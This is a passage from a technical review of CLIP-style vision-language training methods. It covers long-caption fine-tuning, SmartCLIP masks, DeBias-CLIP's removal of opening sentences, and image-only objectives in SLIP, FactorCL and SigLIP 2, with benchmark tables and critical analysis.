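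Some evidence suggests that SuperCLIP also captures fine detail better. When Zhao and colleagues connected each ViT-B encoder to the same language model, the score on the question-answering benchmark MMBench was 49.1 with CLIP and 55.9 with SuperCLIP. They also ranked about 1,000 words from COCO's captions by how similar their embeddings were to those of the images they described. CLIP ranked object names such as "zebras" and "kites" near the top, while SuperCLIP ranked words for actions, states and positions higher than CLIP did. The change also had a drawback, since "bird", "puppy" and "skier" fell into SuperCLIP's bottom 20.

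The loss also ignores word order. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" produce the same target, so word prediction can teach the encoder to detect both colors and both shapes but doesn't reward it for matching each color to the right shape.

### Long captions and what the text encoder does with them

Retraining CLIP on a billion new captions is expensive, so several groups have instead fine-tuned it on a smaller set of long captions. They usually use ShareGPT4V, which has about 1.2 million images with model-written captions averaging 169 tokens. But CLIP's text encoder has room for only three or four sentences. Long-CLIP, which the other methods build on, stretches the encoder's position codes (the numbers that mark each token's place) to cover 248 tokens.

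Xie and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning on these captions raised a ViT-B/16 model's score for finding ShareGPT4V's long captions from 78.2% to 94.1%, but lowered its score on COCO's short ones from 51.8% to 37.4%. They attribute the drop partly to long captions that combine many concepts, and partly to captions of the same image that mention different things. In their example, a COCO photograph shows a teddy bear on a chair with a pen, and one caption mentions the pen while another mentions the chair. They argue that matching the image to both captions pulls its embedding in conflicting directions until it represents only the bear.

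The argument holds if an image embedding has to coincide with each of its captions, as in the simplified loss that Daunhawer and colleagues analysed. CLIP's loss only requires the right caption to score higher than the others. Suppose "bear", "pen" and "chair" are three directions at right angles, and each caption is the sum of what it mentions, scaled to length one. If one caption mentions the bear and the pen, and another the bear and the chair, an image embedding that contains all three equally has a cosine similarity of $2/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.82, to both. Keeping only the bear would lower both similarities to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Santurkar and colleagues also found that CLIP learned better features from five captions per photograph than from one, which counts against the idea that varied captions are harmful in themselves.

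Xie and colleagues propose SmartCLIP, which aligns each caption with only part of the image embedding. A small network takes the text encoder's output and produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros as long as the image embedding. Multiplying the embedding by the mask, entry by entry, keeps the entries relevant to the caption and sets the rest to zero. If three entries represented "bear", "pen" and "chair", the ideal mask for "a bear with a pen" would be (1, 1, 0). The model then compares the masked embedding with the caption's embedding. Training penalizes the number of ones, so the masks keep few entries.

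The mask makes mismatched pairs harder to construct. Using the right caption's mask for every comparison would reveal which caption is correct, and Xie and colleagues found that performance fell sharply with an ordinary contrastive loss. SmartCLIP therefore applies each wrong caption's own mask to the image. It needs the mask network only in training.

SmartCLIP found the right COCO caption for 61.9% of photographs, 10 percentage points more than the original CLIP and 4 more than Long-CLIP. Its effect on classification was mixed, as these results for ViT-L/14 show.

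| Dataset | CLIP | Long-CLIP | SmartCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Country where a photo was taken (Country211) | 31.8% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Types of aircraft | 31.7% | 30.6% | 30.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50.2% | 48.9% | 52.4% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 67.5% | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Facial expressions (FER2013) | 49.0% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the loss on ImageNet to its short class names, but the content of the captions may matter as much. Long descriptions cover scenes and facial expressions, where accuracy rose. However, a captioning model often cannot identify the country or the exact aircraft from the picture, whereas the person who posted it could. Fuller descriptions of what is visible may therefore have displaced knowledge that came from the original captions.

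Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that nearly all long captions begin with a sentence that sums up the picture. This sentence works much like Bleeker and colleagues' numbers. If it is enough to pick out the right image, training does little to make the model use the rest of the caption. For Long-CLIP, the average similarity to the image was 0.320 for the summary sentence and 0.308 for the whole caption.

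Removing the first sentence of each caption in DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed descriptions, lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy at finding the right photograph by 17.1 points. Some of that fall is due to the missing information, but swapping the first and fourth sentences, which removes nothing, still lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. Models without any long-caption training are also sensitive to how a caption begins. Putting "This is a photo." in front of a caption made retrieval worse for OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, with the largest drops for SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

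Their method, DeBias-CLIP, changes only the captions. It trains on each full caption and a second version of it. To make the second version, it drops the opening sentence, picks a random number of the remaining sentences in random order, and puts a random amount of padding in front so that the text encoder has to use its later positions. The training loss is a weighted sum of the two versions' contrastive losses. Lavoie and colleagues added these changes to Long-CLIP one at a time. The table gives the share of captions for which a ViT-B/16 model found the right picture.

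| Training | COCO (short captions) | Urban1k (long captions) | DOCCI (long captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 32.7% | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Second version without the opening sentence | 42.2% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Also sampling sentences | 41.9% | 92.5% | 80.8% |
| Also padding (DeBias-CLIP) | 43.0% | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| SmartCLIP | 42.4% | 87.4% | 78.0% |

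Dropping the opening sentence accounts for almost all of the gain on long captions. SmartCLIP's score on Urban1k also rose, from 87.4% to 92.5%, when Lavoie and colleagues trained it on captions without their opening sentences. The captions already contained the detail, but the models could do their training task without using it. Swapping sentences still lowered DeBias-CLIP's score by 3.5 points, and by more than 6 when the team started from SigLIP or SigLIP 2, so some of the text encoder's bias towards early words remains after fine-tuning.

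DeBias-CLIP adds no parameters and trains on four GPUs. But its gains are in retrieval, where a long query supplies many details at once, so they don't show that a short prompt for a single detail would work better.

### Rewarding what only the image shows

Better captions and better use of them can't help the image encoder keep detail that no caption contains. To keep that detail, the encoder needs a training objective that doesn't rely on captions.

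In *SLIP*, Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) trained a single image encoder on both CLIP's loss and that of SimCLR, which matches two altered copies of the same picture. Each loss has its own final layers, so the encoder can keep detail for SimCLR's task that never reaches the embedding CLIP compares with text. They trained on the 15 million image–text pairs from Flickr that Radford and colleagues had selected.

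| Image encoder | Zero-shot, CLIP | Zero-shot, SLIP | Linear probe, CLIP | Linear probe, SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 32.7% | 38.3% | 59.3% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.6% | 42.8% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 40.4% | 46.2% | 70.5% | 76.0% |

For the largest model, the paper reports a zero-shot gain of 4.8 points, but its two scores differ by 5.8. SimCLR's loss contains no names, so the zero-shot gain must come from image features that are easier to link to the names in captions. The encoder processes three versions of each image, which roughly triples the memory needed for its intermediate results. Fifteen million pairs is also a small training set by current standards, and SuperCLIP's gain shrank from four points to one with longer training.

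Liang and colleagues designed a method, FactorCL, that separates shared from image-only information. It gives each modality one embedding for shared information and another for its own. A training step for an image $x$ and caption $t$ runs like this:

1. Make an altered caption $t'$, and an altered image $x'$ that still shows everything the caption refers to. Flipping the picture is usually safe, but cropping might remove an object that the caption mentions.
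2. Estimate the relevant information that image and caption share. This is the total they share, minus what they still share once the altered copies are known:

$$S \approx I_{\text{low}}(x;t) - I_{\text{up}}(x;t \mid x',t')$$

3. Estimate the image-only information, which is what the image shares with its altered copy minus the shared part:

$$U_x \approx I_{\text{low}}(x;x') - I_{\text{up}}(x;t) + I_{\text{low}}(x;t \mid x',t')$$

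4. Do the same for the caption, then adjust the encoders to increase the sum $S + U_x + U_t$.

Here $I_{\text{low}}$ is a lower bound on mutual information, computed with a contrastive loss. $I_{\text{up}}$ is an upper bound computed from the same learned scores, as their average over true pairs minus their average over mismatched pairs. Adding a lower bound and subtracting an upper bound makes the estimates err on the low side.

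Since there are no labels, training treats any detail that the alterations change as noise and the rest as relevant. Liang and colleagues suggest flips and changes of colour, which would make left and right, or the colour of a car, count as irrelevant. These are among the details that CLIP already handles badly.

On artificial data, ordinary contrastive embeddings contained about 4.5 bits of the information private to the first input, and FactorCL's private embedding contained 7.8. The shared information in the corresponding embedding fell from 12.6 bits to 10.1, so FactorCL gained some of the private information by losing shared information.

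FactorCL's one test on images with captions used figurative phrases, such as a car "as fast as a cheetah". The team continued training CLIP with different losses and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features. FactorCL scored 95.18%, compared with 91.57% for an ordinary contrastive loss. But adding a contrastive loss within each modality, much as SLIP does for images, also scored 95.18%. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/83, so the test may have had only 83 items. FactorCL's lead over the ordinary loss would then be three items.

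SigLIP 2 combines several extra objectives at full scale. Throughout training, a decoder uses the image encoder's patch outputs to write the caption, give the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes, and write a phrase for a region when given its coordinates. The phrases come from the web captions, and an object detector finds the matching regions. Half the time, the decoder must produce all the words of the caption at once, so it can't predict each word from the ones before it. Tschannen and colleagues discard the decoder after training.

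For the last fifth of the run, a second copy of the image encoder acts as a teacher. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's recent weights. The main encoder receives eight partial views of a picture and must match the teacher's output for the whole picture. It must also predict the teacher's features for the half of the image's patches that are hidden from it. The sigmoid loss and the decoder's tasks still use the unaltered picture, so that cropping and masking don't disturb the match between image and text.

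The table compares models of the same size at a resolution of 224 or 256 pixels.

| Test | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (So400m/14) | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Right COCO photograph found (So400m/14) | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Labelling each pixel, PASCAL (So400m/14) | 72.0 | 77.1 |
| Finding the region a phrase describes, RefCOCO (L/16) | 67.3% | 86.0% |

Zero-shot accuracy rose by one point, and the score for locating things rose by almost 19. This is what one would expect if the new losses mainly preserve detail in the patch outputs, which the last two tests use. Tschannen and colleagues credit the decoder for the second gain. LocCa, an earlier model trained with the same decoder tasks, scored higher still, at 88.3%. The other gains are harder to attribute because the training data also changed.

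The added losses take a lot of memory and computation, so Tschannen and colleagues introduced them in stages. They also left the teacher out of a variant that accepts images of different shapes. The losses still leave the text encoder sensitive to sentence order. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first two sentences of DOCCI's captions, SigLIP 2 lost 8.5 points, the most of the four models they tested.

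### Detail that nobody writes down

Image-only losses can keep a car's colour in the encoder even if no caption mentions it, but they can't connect it to the word "red". FactorCL's private embedding has no counterpart in the text, so Liang and colleagues had to train a classifier on labelled examples to use it. SmartCLIP has a similar limit. Xie and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their method can recover everything that at least one caption mentions, and can isolate "bear" even when every caption that mentions the bear also mentions something else. The proof doesn't cover concepts that no caption mentions.

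Longer captions restore only the details their writers include. When Kamath and colleagues asked people for longer captions, they mostly got more of what people already mentioned. Captioning models learn from text that people wrote, so they may leave out the same details. Asking for a particular detail worked better in Kamath and colleagues' experiment and in the captions for MicroCLIP, but someone has to know in advance which detail a later task will need.

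Software can sometimes supply details that people leave out of captions. Hardly anyone writes down the coordinates of a dog in a photograph, but SigLIP 2's detector produced such coordinates for its training images, and the model improved most at locating things. Distances had no similar source. SigLIP 2's frozen features do predict depth in indoor scenes better than SigLIP's, with the error falling from 0.576 to 0.493, so the encoder represents distance more accurately. But Tschannen and colleagues had to train an extra layer or decoder on measured depths to get those predictions. A prompt about the distance to the nearest car would still depend on captions that state such distances, which almost nobody writes.
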